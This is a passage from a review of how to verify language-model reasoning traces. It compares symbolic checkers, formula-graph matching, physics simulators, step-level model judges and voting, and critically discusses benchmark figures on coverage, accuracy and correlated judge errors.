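|---|---|---|---|---|---|
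| Gemini 2.5 Pro, level 4 | 63.3 | 71.4 | 78.6 | 71.4 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, level 5 | 29.3 | 27.3 | 36.4 | 54.5 | 63.6 |
| o4-mini-high, level 4 | 53.0 | 64.3 | 71.4 | 71.4 | 78.6 |
| o4-mini-high, level 5 | 21.1 | 18.2 | 27.3 | 36.4 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, level 3 | 52.5 | 18.2 | 72.7 | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, level 4 | 13.1 | 7.1 | 35.7 | 57.1 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, level 5 | 1.5 | 0 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 18.2 |

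The verifier did better than the most common answer in four of the seven rows and worse in one, but the problem sets are tiny. Level 5 has eleven problems, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 36.4% to 54.5% is two more problems solved, and its drop on level 4 is one problem out of fourteen. On 20 competition mathematics problems, the verifier and the most common answer both scored 80% with the same model.

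It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from SymPy. The model judge assesses a solution as a whole, while the verifier checks each step, and working step by step might help even without any scripts. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that both contribute, but they don't report an experiment with the same step-by-step instructions and no SymPy, which would separate the two effects.

The paper mentions a comparison with manual grading but gives no figure for the agreement. It reports that 88% of steps were correct, but this figure comes from the model's own grading. The verifier's rates of false acceptance and false rejection are therefore unknown.

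Gao and colleagues do list which kinds of mathematics the verifier can handle:

| Operation | Can the verifier check it? |
|---|---|
| Algebra with polynomials and fractions of polynomials | Yes |
| Standard derivatives and integrals | Yes |
| Residues at poles (a tool for complex integrals) | Yes |
| Approximations and limits | Partially |
| General tensor calculations (general relativity) | No |
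| Advanced path integrals (quantum field theory) | No |

The model sometimes marked a solution down because it couldn't verify a correct step of an unsupported type. It should have returned "unable to decide".

### Matching a trace against a graph of formulas

Zhao and colleagues take the language model out of the comparison by using a reference solution. Their problems come from a book of qualifying questions for physics doctorates. A language model turned each published solution into a graph, in which every key formula is a node and arrows run to it from the formulas it depends on. For the thrown ball, the graph might look like this:

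| Formula | Depends on |
|---|---|
| 1. Horizontal speed: *v*ₓ = *v* cos *θ* | – |
| 2. Upward speed: *v*ᵧ = *v* sin *θ* | – |
| 3. Flight time: *t* = 2*v*ᵧ/*g* | 2 |
| 4. Distance: *R* = *v*² sin 2*θ*/*g* | 1 and 3 |

A program compares each formula in the trace with each formula in the graph. It first replaces physical constants and units with standard forms, so that 50 Hz and 50 s⁻¹ count as the same. Then it picks one variable at random, gives the others random values, solves both equations for the chosen variable and compares the solutions. The solutions match if they differ by no more than about one part in a million. The program accepts a match between the formulas after at least ten successful trials without a mismatch and gives up after 40 trials.

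Repeating the trial with different variables catches errors that a single trial could miss. Suppose two formulas for a position are identical except that the correction term is twice as large in one, and the correction is about a hundred-millionth of the total. Solving for the position gives nearly the same number from both formulas, so they appear to match, but solving for the size of the correction gives values that differ by a factor of two. Zhao and colleagues estimate that one trial would miss this error about half the time and ten trials would miss it about once in a thousand.

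If the program can't solve the equations often enough, it declares them different. Here too, an undecided case becomes a rejection.

A trace gets credit for every formula it matches and for everything that formula depends on. If it contains only formula 3, it also gets credit for formula 2 and scores 50%. If it contains only formula 4, it scores 100%, even if it reached that formula by a wrong argument or a guess. False formulas elsewhere in the trace don't lower the score, because they match nothing. The score therefore measures how far a trace got toward the answer but doesn't show that its steps were valid. A correct but unusual approach gets no credit until it reaches a formula in the graph.

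The best model in the tests, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, got 29.4% of final answers right and had an average step score of 54.1%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that judging by final answers alone severely underestimates reasoning ability. Part of the gap comes from the scoring method, since a correct answer receives full credit and a wrong answer can still receive some. If every correct answer scored 100%, the solutions with wrong answers averaged about 35%, which still suggests that they often completed part of the reference route before failing.

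Two physics experts also graded solutions to 70 of the problems. To measure agreement with the experts, Zhao and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two graders rank all solutions in the same order and around 0 if their rankings are unrelated. Their program scored 0.35, a model judge 0.29 and an earlier step-based method 0.21. With only 70 solutions, the program's lead over the model judge could easily be chance, and 0.35 is fairly weak agreement.

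The most common first errors in the solutions were false assumptions, mistakes in algebra or calculation, and misunderstandings of the physical process. Recalculating a line finds only the algebra and calculation mistakes. If a trace starts from the wrong physical model, every later calculation can still be right. *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that a large fraction of errors started this way.

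### Running the situation in a simulator

A simulator starts from the physical situation instead of an equation in the trace. To check the claim that a ball thrown at 20 m/s and 45 degrees lands 40.8 m away, an auditor creates a scene with gravity, flat ground and a ball with that initial velocity. The simulator updates the ball's position and velocity in small time steps until the ball lands, and the auditor compares the distance it traveled with the claim.

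Because the time steps introduce small errors, the comparison needs a tolerance. At 5%, any claim between 38.7 and 42.8 m passes. Near 45 degrees the distance barely depends on the angle, so a trace with the wrong angle would also pass if that angle were between 36 and 54 degrees. A tighter tolerance would catch more of these errors but might reject an answer of 40.0 m, which comes from rounding *g* to 10.

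The result also depends on what the scene includes. With air resistance, a baseball thrown this way lands after only about 34 m. If the question says to ignore air resistance but the scene includes it, the simulator rejects the correct claim of 40.8 m. If the question is about a real baseball but the scene has no air, the simulator wrongly accepts the same claim.

Even with the right assumptions, the simulator confirms only the result, not the derivation. A trace that used the wrong formula *v*²/*g* would pass at 45 degrees. Rerunning the simulation at 30 degrees would expose the error if the trace states a general formula that the auditor can apply to the new angle.

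### Models that experiment in a simulator

*PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find answers by running experiments. The benchmark has 105 classical mechanics scenes in MuJoCo, a rigid-body simulator. A model can use 26 tools, for example to push an object, read its velocity or advance time, and has between 5 and 20 rounds to answer a question such as which of two spheres is hollow. A numerical answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the stored answer.

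Chan and colleagues also measured groundedness, the share of numerical claims in a model's reasoning that come from an earlier tool result. All figures in the table are percentages, and groundedness is averaged over all round limits.

| Model | Correct, 5 rounds | Correct, 20 rounds | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.5 | 66.7 | 59.8 |
| Kimi K-2.5 | 27.4 | 56.2 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 42.3 | 53.3 | 51.4 |
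| GPT-5.5 | 51.4 | 50.5 | 72.9 |
| GLM-5 | 46.7 | 48.6 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.5 | 40.5 | 54.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.7 | 27.6 | 71.2 |

Of PhysMent's measures, groundedness comes closest to checking individual claims, but it tests where a number came from, not whether the model used it properly. Qwen 3.5 took 71% of its numbers from the simulator and still had the lowest accuracy.

The simulator can also return a number that is wrong for the question. In one scene, a model pushed two blocks with equal force to compare how far they slid. The low-friction block moved 0.1 m and the high-friction block moved 4 m, because the scene file contained incorrect friction values. The model identified the result as physically implausible but still used it and gave the wrong answer. In another scene, the question gave a disk's mass as 2 kg, but the simulator had calculated 3.14 kg from the disk's shape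 and density. GPT-5.5 used the simulator's mass and got an energy of 19.6 joules instead of 12.5.

The tolerance hid a smaller error. A model was asked for the period of a two-meter pendulum but failed to set it swinging, so it used the textbook formula instead and calculated 2.843 seconds. The formula gives 2.837. The answer was well within the 5% tolerance, so it would count as correct despite the arithmetic error and the failed experiment.

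Engineers use more elaborate simulators for problems such as heat flow through a machine part. These simulators use finite element analysis, which divides an object into many small pieces and solves the physical equations approximately on each. *FEABench* (Mudur, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models can operate COMSOL, a commercial program of this kind. The benchmark has 15 manually verified problems with known target values and 200 more without them. The model must write the commands that define the shape, materials, physics and solver settings. Under the strictest measure, the computed value must be within 10% of the target.

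With the best strategy, 88% of the commands ran. This is weak evidence that the physics was right, since COMSOL will run a command that sets a temperature in the wrong unit. Mudur and colleagues therefore had a language model review the commands once more than 90% of them ran. To check the simulator's result, the reviewer also compared it with a rough estimate it had made beforehand.

In both PhysMent and FEABench, the model uses a simulator to find an answer, and the main test of success is whether that answer is close enough to a stored value. Neither uses the simulator to judge single steps of a free-form trace, though this would be possible for some claims. If a trace includes the claim that the thrown ball moves at 14.1 m/s at the top of its path, a program could stop the simulation there and read the speed. It would first have to build the scene from the text and work out which object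 and moment the claim refers to.

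## Relying on model judges or on voting

All the checkers described so far depend on a language model to choose the claims, translate them, label the units or build the simulated scene. Some researchers conclude that most of an audit is a matter of judgment anyway, so they have a model judge the steps directly and add symbolic checkers for the parts that code can compute. Voting takes less compute and ignores the steps. The model answers the same question many times, and the system trusts an answer if enough attempts agree on it.

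### Why an audit needs judgment

Whether an argument works often depends on a step that is not a calculation. A model judge that interprets the question correctly can detect false assumptions that recomputing each line would miss, such as those Zhao and colleagues often found in physics solutions. It can also evaluate a reasoning trace in any subject without a library of formal definitions.

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, ask how people can evaluate models whose work they can no longer follow from start to finish. They give three reasons why formal verification won't solve this problem. Many important tasks are hard to formalize, and even in mathematics, formalizing a proof can take more effort than writing it. The specification may also be wrong. If someone formalizes "at most five" as "fewer than five", a solution can satisfy the formal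 statement and still fail the real task. Finally, if a model writes a formal proof too long for people to read, they have to trust the model they are evaluating.

The last reason is weak, because the kernel checks the 13 million lines of Lean behind the Fermat proof and nobody has to read them. The autumn 2026 projects also make formalization look less difficult, at least in mathematics. The point about specifications still holds, since proof assistants can't check whether a statement is the one its author meant to prove.

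Marro and colleagues propose having models criticize one another's answers. A critic has to name a specific error and supply evidence, such as a counterexample, so a judge only has to decide one narrow claim. In their test, eight models answered one another's questions in 44 areas of mathematics. The rankings barely changed when GPT-3.5, the weakest of the eight, replaced people as the final judge, but people had decided only 44 of about 620 disputes over answers, so the change could have had little effect. Better evidence is that all eight models were good critics. Their verdicts on answers matched those of a stronger model in 88% to 96% of cases, even though the share of their own answers that were correct ranged from 16% to 99%. However, the stronger model is itself a judge and may be wrong.

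### Marking each step verified, open or flawed

A judge that reads a whole proof at once can miss a false step because the surrounding text is fluent and mostly right. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) tries to prevent this by having an agent work through every step in detail.

The agent splits the proof into small steps and marks each one open. For each step, it writes a longer version of the argument and lists what the argument relies on: statements from the proof itself, results from the literature and trivial background facts. It may mark the step verified only if the longer version has no gaps and every outside result comes with a proof or a precise source. To mark a step flawed, it must show the flaw, such as a false statement or a theorem whose conditions don't hold. It then checks the step again and reopens it if the objection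 is only about wording or convention. If the agent can't justify a step but can't show a flaw in it either, the step stays open.

The agent accepts a proof when every step is verified and rejects it when it has confirmed a flaw. It also rejects the proof after five consecutive rounds without progress, so it can reject a correct proof because of an undecided step.

Sun tested the agent on 21 AI-written proofs of research-level problems, of which experts judged 11 valid and 10 invalid. For an invalid proof, a method also had to locate a faulty step. The table gives averages over three trials.

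| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Total correct (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof, told to be strict | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's agent | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The agent accepted no invalid proof, which was Sun's main aim. But reading one sentence at a time, without the rules about premises and sources, gave the same total. The two methods differ by one proof in each column, which is too little to support Sun's claim that the rules are indispensable. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right when Sun just asked it to find flaws or nontrivial gaps, though Sun suspects that the model's training included material about these public problems.

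The three valid proofs that the agent rejected all relied on unstated conventions. Two of them concern a matrix that the problem describes as positive semidefinite. Such a matrix can have zeros on its diagonal, so dividing by the diagonal entries isn't always allowed, but experts in the field assume that these entries are positive. A proof assistant would also have rejected the division, so a strict judge can lose one of the advantages that judges are supposed to have over proof assistants.

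### Rewriting the argument for the judge

A model judge may do better if each step states exactly what it assumes. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite a proof as short modules, each with premises, a conclusion and an argument in ordinary language. The model then checks each module separately.

In one olympiad solution, an earlier result was that a set *S* can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma treated this as meaning that all nonzero members of *S* have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The module placed the two statements side by side, and the judge caught the mistake.

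Barkallah and colleagues also tried the method on 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error. It found more of the known errors than a judge that read the paper directly, but both approaches still missed roughly 40% after eight runs with a small model. On 16 expert-refereed proofs, a single run with the stronger GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors with modules and 54% without them.

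Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, describe a similar system for deciding which answers to trust. One model answers the question, and another rewrites the solution as a series of states, lists of what the argument has established so far. Each change between states needs a justification, which can be a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. A judge decides whether the justification covers everything that changed. For example, a computation can justify going from 2*x* + 3 = 7 to *x* = 2, but it can't justify dividing by a quantity that might be zero.

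If a judge rejects a step, another model can overrule the objection as pedantic or add a standard convention as an explicit premise. After a limited number of repairs, the system either certifies the answer or gives none.

Saldivar and Slivinski tested the judges on 95 proofs with one planted error each. GPT-5.5 judged the proofs both step by step and as a whole.

| Planted error | Proofs | Caught step by step | Caught reading the whole proof |
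|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Invented citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Arithmetic | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The format helps with hidden premises and invented citations but not with arithmetic, where an algebra system would be the more reliable tool.

The advantage disappears when the task is to pick out correct answers. Theoria certified its answers to 105 of 185 expert-level questions, and 96 of those answers (91.4%) were correct. Two models that only rated their confidence in each whole answer did about as well, with 97 and 98 correct answers among their top 105. Saldivar and Slivinski argue that Theoria is still useful because it fails on different questions. It shared two errors with one of these judges and four with the other. But the two judges also shared only four errors with each other, so the small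 overlap is weak evidence that Theoria's format is the reason it fails on different questions.

### VeryTrace, a mix of code and judges

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) checks what it can of a reasoning trace with code and leaves the rest to a model judge. One model lists the question's facts, assumptions and constraints. It is given only the question, because seeing the trace could lead it to leave out a constraint that the trace violates. Another model then translates the trace into steps of four types: compute, assume, deduce and conclude.

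Suppose a robot on a grid is at (3, 4), faces west and must never enter the cell (2, 3). If the trace moves it forward to (2, 4), code can recalculate the position, confirm that the step refers only to earlier steps, and check that the new cell isn't the forbidden one. Another step might say that a robot facing east will face north after turning left. If the translation states this only in words, a model judge decides whether it follows from the premises. The judge also decides whether the final answer follows from the steps. If any check fails, the original model receives a report on the faulty step and revises its trace, for up to five rounds.

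The table gives the percentage of correct answers with a Qwen3 reasoning model. "Best prompting method" is the better of two earlier methods that use only prompts to make the model check its work.

| Task | No verification | Best prompting method | VeryTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (30 problems) | 83.3 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| Robot planning (300 problems) | 60.3 | 70.0 | 89.3 |
| Family relationships in stories | 36.0 | 70.3 | 70.0 |

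Zhong and colleagues use judges to check deductions in every task, and code to check some calculations and constraints. To measure how much the code contributes, they replaced it with judges. Accuracy in competition mathematics fell from 90.0% to 83.3%, a difference of two problems that erased the gain from verification. In robot planning, the number of solved problems fell from 271 to 260, but judges alone still achieved most of the improvement. For the stories, code had checked only 2.8% of the calculation steps, compared with 80.7% in competition mathematics, and replacing it made little difference.

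VeryTrace had a false acceptance rate of 9.7% and a false rejection rate of 11.4% as a standalone verifier on the grade-school problems of ProcessBench. Most of the errors probably came from the translation and the judges.

The number of checks grows in proportion to the length of the trace, and each round of revision repeats the translation and the checks. Zhong and colleagues warn that this becomes expensive for very long traces but give no token counts or prices. Their expenses therefore can't be compared directly with those of Liu and colleagues' Lean system, which makes about eight model queries per step.

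### Certified answers compared with voting

In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested Theoria with small open-weight models. The team includes both of Theoria's creators. In their main test, they ran the system three times on each of 100 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

The model's first answer was correct in 56.3% of cases. Theoria certified an answer in 105 of the 300 attempts (35% coverage), and 92 of those answers (87.6%) were correct. Certified answers were more often correct when the system had not added a convention, such as setting the speed of light to 1 (52 of 54, compared with 40 of 51 when it had). On 30 competition problems, accuracy rose from 48.9% overall to 94.7% among certified answers, but the system certified only 19 of 90 attempts. On an easier set of mathematics problems, where the model was already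 right 96.7% of the time, certification raised accuracy by less than two points and reduced coverage by 13 points.

Voting can be just as selective if the system answers only when enough attempts agree. Multiple-choice questions suit voting because a program can count letters, whereas with other answers it would first have to recognize equivalent forms. Theoria used an average of 44,761 output tokens per question and a single attempt used 5,284, so eight attempts fit within the same output budget.

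| Method | Questions answered | Correct among those answered |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, no selection | 100% | 56.3% |
| Theoria | 35% | 87.6% |
| Eight attempts, all must agree | 35% | 82.9% |
| Thirty attempts, missing answers count as disagreement | 35% | 82.9% |
| Thirty attempts, all that gave an answer must agree | 41% | 92.7% |

With eight attempts, 29 of the 35 selected answers were correct. Theoria's lead of 4.8 percentage points has a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so the data don't show which method is better. Thirty attempts can beat Theoria on both measures, but they use about 1.6 times as many tokens in total. The result also depends on how the system treats attempts that produced no answer.

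Theoria also returns a chain of steps that someone can inspect, which voting doesn't. Gupta and colleagues tested whether these chains were sound by giving them to outside models without the answer key. These auditors accepted 61.0% to 67.6% of the 105 certified chains, depending on how the team combined their verdicts. The only auditor that read all 105 reported an unsupported step in 20 and an incorrect step in 14, though 25 of these 34 chains had the correct answer. Some of the objections may be unfair, because the auditors saw a shortened version of each chain. No person or proof assistant checked whether the objections were right.

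The auditors didn't always agree with each other either. A GPT model and a Claude model gave the same verdict on 46 of the 57 chains that both checked. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.57. Two pairs of smaller open-weight models scored 0.04 and −0.01. These scores are low partly because the smaller models accepted roughly nine chains in ten, which lowers kappa even when most verdicts match.

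Theoria often declined to answer for reasons other than a judge's objection. In a separate diagnostic run on 100 questions, 12 attempts crashed. Of the 88 that finished, 52 never reached a judge because the model couldn't produce a valid chain in the required format, and another 15 ended when the rewriting model rejected the solution. One common fault was putting a fact's label where the answer should go. A user would therefore usually be wrong to take "declined" to mean that the reasoning is flawed.

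Gupta and colleagues disabled the shell and algebra tools, so their experiments included no symbolic checker. The results can't show whether Lean or SymPy would have accepted the disputed chains, or whether adding such a checker would have beaten voting. The formatting failures are still relevant to symbolic checkers, which also need a model to put its working into a strict format. The judges' objections give a rough idea of what checking by code could add. Only 11.2% were about arithmetic, while 44.4% were about hidden premises, but models also assigned these labels.

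### Judges that make the same mistakes

Defenders of symbolic checkers reply that a judge may make the same mistakes as the model it judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges mark wrong answers as correct when they make the same error themselves. This inflates the scores of models weaker than the judge.

A panel of different judges helps less than its size suggests. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of *r*, the panel carries about as much information as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine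 independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together.

Kohli's judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, and the answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The test deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. The most accurate judges shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so using better models may not make a panel more independent.

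Shared errors matter most when correct work is rare. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-5 judged 48 proofs of hard olympiad problems. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. A majority vote over five judgments didn't solve the problem, and neither did giving the judge a correct solution. In *LemmaBench* (2026), mathematicians reviewed 44 proofs of research-level lemmas that a model judge had accepted. They confirmed between 67% and 83% of them, depending on which model wrote the proofs. Newer judges probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a user can't tell from the verdict alone which acceptances are wrong.

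Voting has the same weakness even more clearly, because all the attempts usually come from one model. If that model misreads a question in the same way every time, the attempts will all agree on a wrong answer.

A judge's verdict is also hard to reproduce. Gupta and colleagues kept the settings and the random seed fixed, yet their three runs certified 33, 35 and 37 of the same 100 questions. A proof assistant always gives the same verdict on the same file, but this applies only to the formal statement. If a model translates the trace, the translation can vary from run to run, and the translator can share a misunderstanding with the model that wrote the trace, as a judge can.

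The two approaches can also work together. Marro and colleagues' critics have to back their objections with evidence, and a program can test some kinds of evidence. For example, a judge that objects to the lemma about the set *S* could offer {1, −2} as a counterexample. A few lines of code would confirm that this set satisfies the premise and violates the conclusion, so nobody would have to trust the judge.

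## How much of a trace checkers reach

Programs that apply fixed rules can settle some claims in a trace without anyone having to trust a judge. The share they settle depends on the subject and on what one counts.

### One trace, line by line

Suppose someone asks a model how high the heat from burning 10 g of ethanol could lift a 1,000 kg mass, and the model writes the nine lines in the first column.

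| Line of the trace | What a program can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ethanol is CCO. | Naming software turns the name into a structure, and a chemistry toolkit compares the two | Decided |
| C₂H₅OH + 3 O₂ → 2 CO₂ + 3 H₂O | A toolkit counts the atoms on each side | Necessary condition only |
| 10 g is 0.217 mol. | A toolkit supplies the molar mass, and an algebra system divides | Decided |
| Combustion releases 1,367 kJ/mol. | A program looks up the value | Needs a data source |
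| So the heat is 297 kJ. | An algebra system multiplies | Decided |
| Assume an engine with 25% efficiency. | A range check confirms that the value is between 0 and 100% | Needs a judgment |
| The height is *h* = *E*/(*mg*). | A unit checker confirms that the right side is a length | Necessary condition only |
| This gives 7.6 m. | An algebra system recalculates the height | Decided |
| The method is practical. | Nothing | Needs a judgment |

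RDKit alone can't check even the first line. It can compute that CCO (ethanol) has the formula C₂H₆O, but COC (dimethyl ether) has the same formula, so a matching formula doesn't confirm the compound's name. The audit therefore also needs software that applies chemical naming rules.

The reaction equation balances, but so does C₂H₅OH + 2 O₂ → 2 CO + 3 H₂O, which describes burning with too little air and releases about 40% less heat. The formula for the height passes the unit check whether *E* is the engine's work of 74 kJ or the full 297 kJ, which would give 30 m. A proof assistant could prove that *h* = *E*/(*mg*) follows from *E* = *mgh*, but not that all of the engine's work goes into lifting the mass.

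A program could also calculate ethanol's heat of combustion from the standard enthalpies of formation of ethanol, carbon dioxide and water. The result would match, but it would add little evidence. Chemists usually obtain ethanol's enthalpy of formation by burning ethanol and measuring the heat, so the calculation mostly recovers the measurement it is supposed to test.

Programs decide four of the nine lines in this trace, a coverage of 44%. With the same tools, coverage rises to 67% if passing a necessary condition counts as acceptance, and to 78% if a data table is also trusted. Coverage is 100% if we count only the lines that contain arithmetic, and 0% if we count only whole traces, because some lines remain undecided.

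The undecided lines also affect the answer most. Rounding in the three calculations changes the height by a few centimeters, whereas an efficiency of 40% instead of 25% would raise it from 7.6 m to 12 m.

### Published coverage figures

In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025), a model answered questions about code and explained its reasoning, and people judged which explanations were valid. A formal verifier proved 18 of the 88 valid explanations and returned "don't know" for the other 70. Human reviewers attributed the "don't know" results to inconsistent output from the model that translated the explanations, so better translation might considerably increase the number proved.

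The table compares it with figures for the checkers in the previous sections.

| Checker | Reported figure | Denominator | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant | 57% proved | All steps of traces on competition mathematics | Liu and colleagues |
| Logic solver | 15% to 45% passed | Whole traces, in three subjects | Feng and colleagues |
| Program verifier | 20% proved | Valid explanations of code | *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* |
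| Chemistry toolkit | All, by design | Fields of an expert-made template | Guo and colleagues |
| Type and unit checker | 56% with an accepted attempt | Grade-school questions | Perrier |
| Algebra system | 83% ran a script | Checks that the verifier chose to make | Gao and colleagues |
| Simulator | 51% to 74% traced to a tool result | Numerical claims about simulated scenes | Chan and colleagues |
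| Code within a mixed system | 81% in mathematics, 3% for family relationships | Checks of calculation steps | Zhong and colleagues |
| Model judge | 35% certified | Attempts at graduate-level science questions | Gupta and colleagues |

These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the checkers because they depend on what is counted. Liu and colleagues' figure is 57% of all steps, but 81% of the statements that Lean could read. For whole traces it would be almost zero, because every step would need a proof.

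The chemistry figure is high because the template contains only fields that a fixed rule can test. Guo and colleagues also discarded ambiguous reaction records before testing any model. They say new rules would be needed for three-dimensional molecular shape, quantum chemistry, laboratory procedures and the binding of drugs to proteins.

Some of the figures depend on the quality of the reasoning as well as the reach of the checker. Feng and colleagues' solver and Gupta and colleagues' judges accept fewer traces when the model makes more mistakes, even if they work perfectly. The code verifier's 20% avoids this problem because it is calculated only from explanations that people had found valid.

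The share of steps that code can check also depends on how finely the reasoning is divided. Zhong and colleagues told the model to break its reasoning into the smallest possible steps and to list the premises and calculation for each. A line with three multiplications then becomes three calculation steps, each easy for code to check. Their 81% figure also excludes deductions. When the system tested whether a state satisfied the problem's constraints, code handled only 10.8% of the checks in mathematics and 0.8% for family relationships. The share was higher in robot planning, at 36% to 43%, where a constraint is often a forbidden cell on a grid.

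Ideally, an auditor would have a random sample of ordinary traces with every claim that fixed rules could decide marked. Liu and colleagues come closest, with 43,652 steps from traces that a model wrote freely, but only in mathematics. Of these steps, 12,843 never became valid Lean statements. These include both steps with nothing to check, such as summaries, and steps that the translator couldn't express. The translator had instructions to formalize every numerical operation, however simple, so easy arithmetic probably accounts for a good part of the 57%.

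None of the other studies in the table counts decidable claims in a random sample of ordinary traces, so their figures don't measure what share of the claims in a typical chemistry or physics trace a checker could decide.

### What the checkers leave over

The claims that checkers don't cover fall into six groups. Better tools would help with most of these groups, but each includes questions that no fixed rule can settle.

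| Kind | Example | What a better tool could test | What no rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of method | Using *h* = *E*/(*mg*) | Whether the formula's stated conditions hold | Whether an approximation is good enough for the purpose |
| Modeling assumption | 25% efficiency | Whether the value breaks a physical limit | Which engine the question has in mind |
| Measured fact | 1,367 kJ/mol | Whether a trusted table gives the same value for the same conditions | Whether the measurement was right |
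| Missing step or omitted case | No mention of the state of the water | Whether the written premises imply the answer | Which unmentioned effects matter |
| Vague wording | "Practical" | Whether the method meets a definition, once someone supplies one | Which definition the writer meant |
| Planning talk | "Let me find the heat first" | Whether the sentence contains a hidden claim | Whether the plan is a sensible use of effort |

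A model judge can offer an opinion on anything in the last column, but nobody can prove it right.

Other claims are out of reach only because current software is limited. For example, Gao and colleagues want to build specialized tools for the tensor calculations that SymPy can't handle. Zhong and colleagues plan to send more of their deductions to logic solvers and proof assistants.

### Choosing the wrong physics

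A checker can cover most of the claims in a trace and still miss most of the errors. In *CMPhysBench*, the condensed matter physics benchmark, GPT-4o sorted the errors behind wrong answers. The largest group was misuse of a concept or physical model, which made up 66.5% of GPT-4o's own errors and 56.3% of DeepSeek-V3's. Mathematical and logical errors typically made up 20% to 30%, and unit errors less than 2%.

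A unit checker would probably catch slightly more than 2%, since a wrong formula or an algebra mistake can also make the units inconsistent. Based on these figures, though, a program that recalculates every line would probably miss most errors for several models. GPT-4o may have misjudged some of the causes, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Concept misuse was below 35% for the stronger models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it may account for a smaller share of errors in newer models.

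Zheng, Qiao and Huang (2026) examined errors of this kind in engineering with *TPS-CalcBench*. The benchmark has 420 problems about thermal protection systems, which keep vehicles from overheating at hypersonic speeds (above roughly five times the speed of sound). Engineers can solve all the problems with textbook formulas, without a simulator, so an algebra system should handle the calculations well. But the right formula depends on the physical regime, such as how fast the air flows and whether it reacts chemically.

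One task is to prove that, at very high speeds, a body's pressure coefficient no longer depends on the Mach number *M*, its speed divided by the speed of sound. The pressure coefficient is the surface pressure minus the pressure of the surrounding air, scaled by the air's density and speed. GPT-5.2 used a simplified theory that Zheng and colleagues consider valid only up to about Mach 3. The model stretched the coordinates by a factor of √(*M*² − 1), which removes *M* from the equation for the flow, and concluded that the pressure coefficient doesn't depend on *M*. A model judge gave the proof 20 points out of 100, with no credit for the choice of formula.

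The conclusion is what the task asked for, so comparing final answers would not reveal a problem. An algebra system would also accept the change of coordinates, which is correct algebra, and a unit checker would find no error because the units match.

A more thorough recalculation could still have shown that the proof was wrong, because its conclusion is false even within the simplified theory. Stretching the coordinates only moves *M* from the equation into the condition at the body's surface. For a flat surface tilted by a small angle *θ*, the theory gives a pressure coefficient of 2*θ*/√(*M*² − 1). With *θ* = 0.1 radians, this falls from 0.041 at Mach 5 to 0.010 at Mach 20. The part of the proof that Zheng and colleagues quote omits the step from the equation to the pressure, so a program that checks only the written lines would not calculate the pressure.

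Checking the choice of regime itself requires a different kind of rule. Zheng and colleagues compiled 847 equations, each with the conditions under which it applies, and gave the models the most relevant ones with each problem. The average score from the judge rose by 2.4 points for GPT-5.2 and by 15.6 for MiniMax-M2.5, one of the weakest models. The models received the conditions as advice, but a program could also use them as a check. It could compare the Mach number in the problem with the range listed for the formula and reject the simplified theory at Mach 20. Such a rule would be less reliable near the limit of a range, because the approximation gets worse gradually and the cutoff is a convention.

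Choosing the wrong formula was the most frequent error label in the study, but it accounted for only about 18% of all labels, and many of the judge's responses were cut off before they listed any errors. In a further experiment, Zheng and colleagues gave two models either a calculator or a one-page sheet of the benchmark's 20 most-used formulas. They conclude that formula choice matters more than arithmetic. The table shows the percentage of answers within 1% of the correct value.

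| Model | No help | Calculator | Formula sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52.4 | 57.1 | 54.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.3 | 38.1 | 40.5 |

The calculator left the judge's scores for formula choice unchanged, as one would expect. But GPT-5.2 got more answers right with the calculator than with the formula sheet, which doesn't fit the conclusion well. All six percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 42, which suggests that the experiment used only 42 problems. If so, each model got two more answers right with the calculator, while with the sheet GPT-5.2 got one more right and Claude three more. These differences are too small to show which kind of error dominates.

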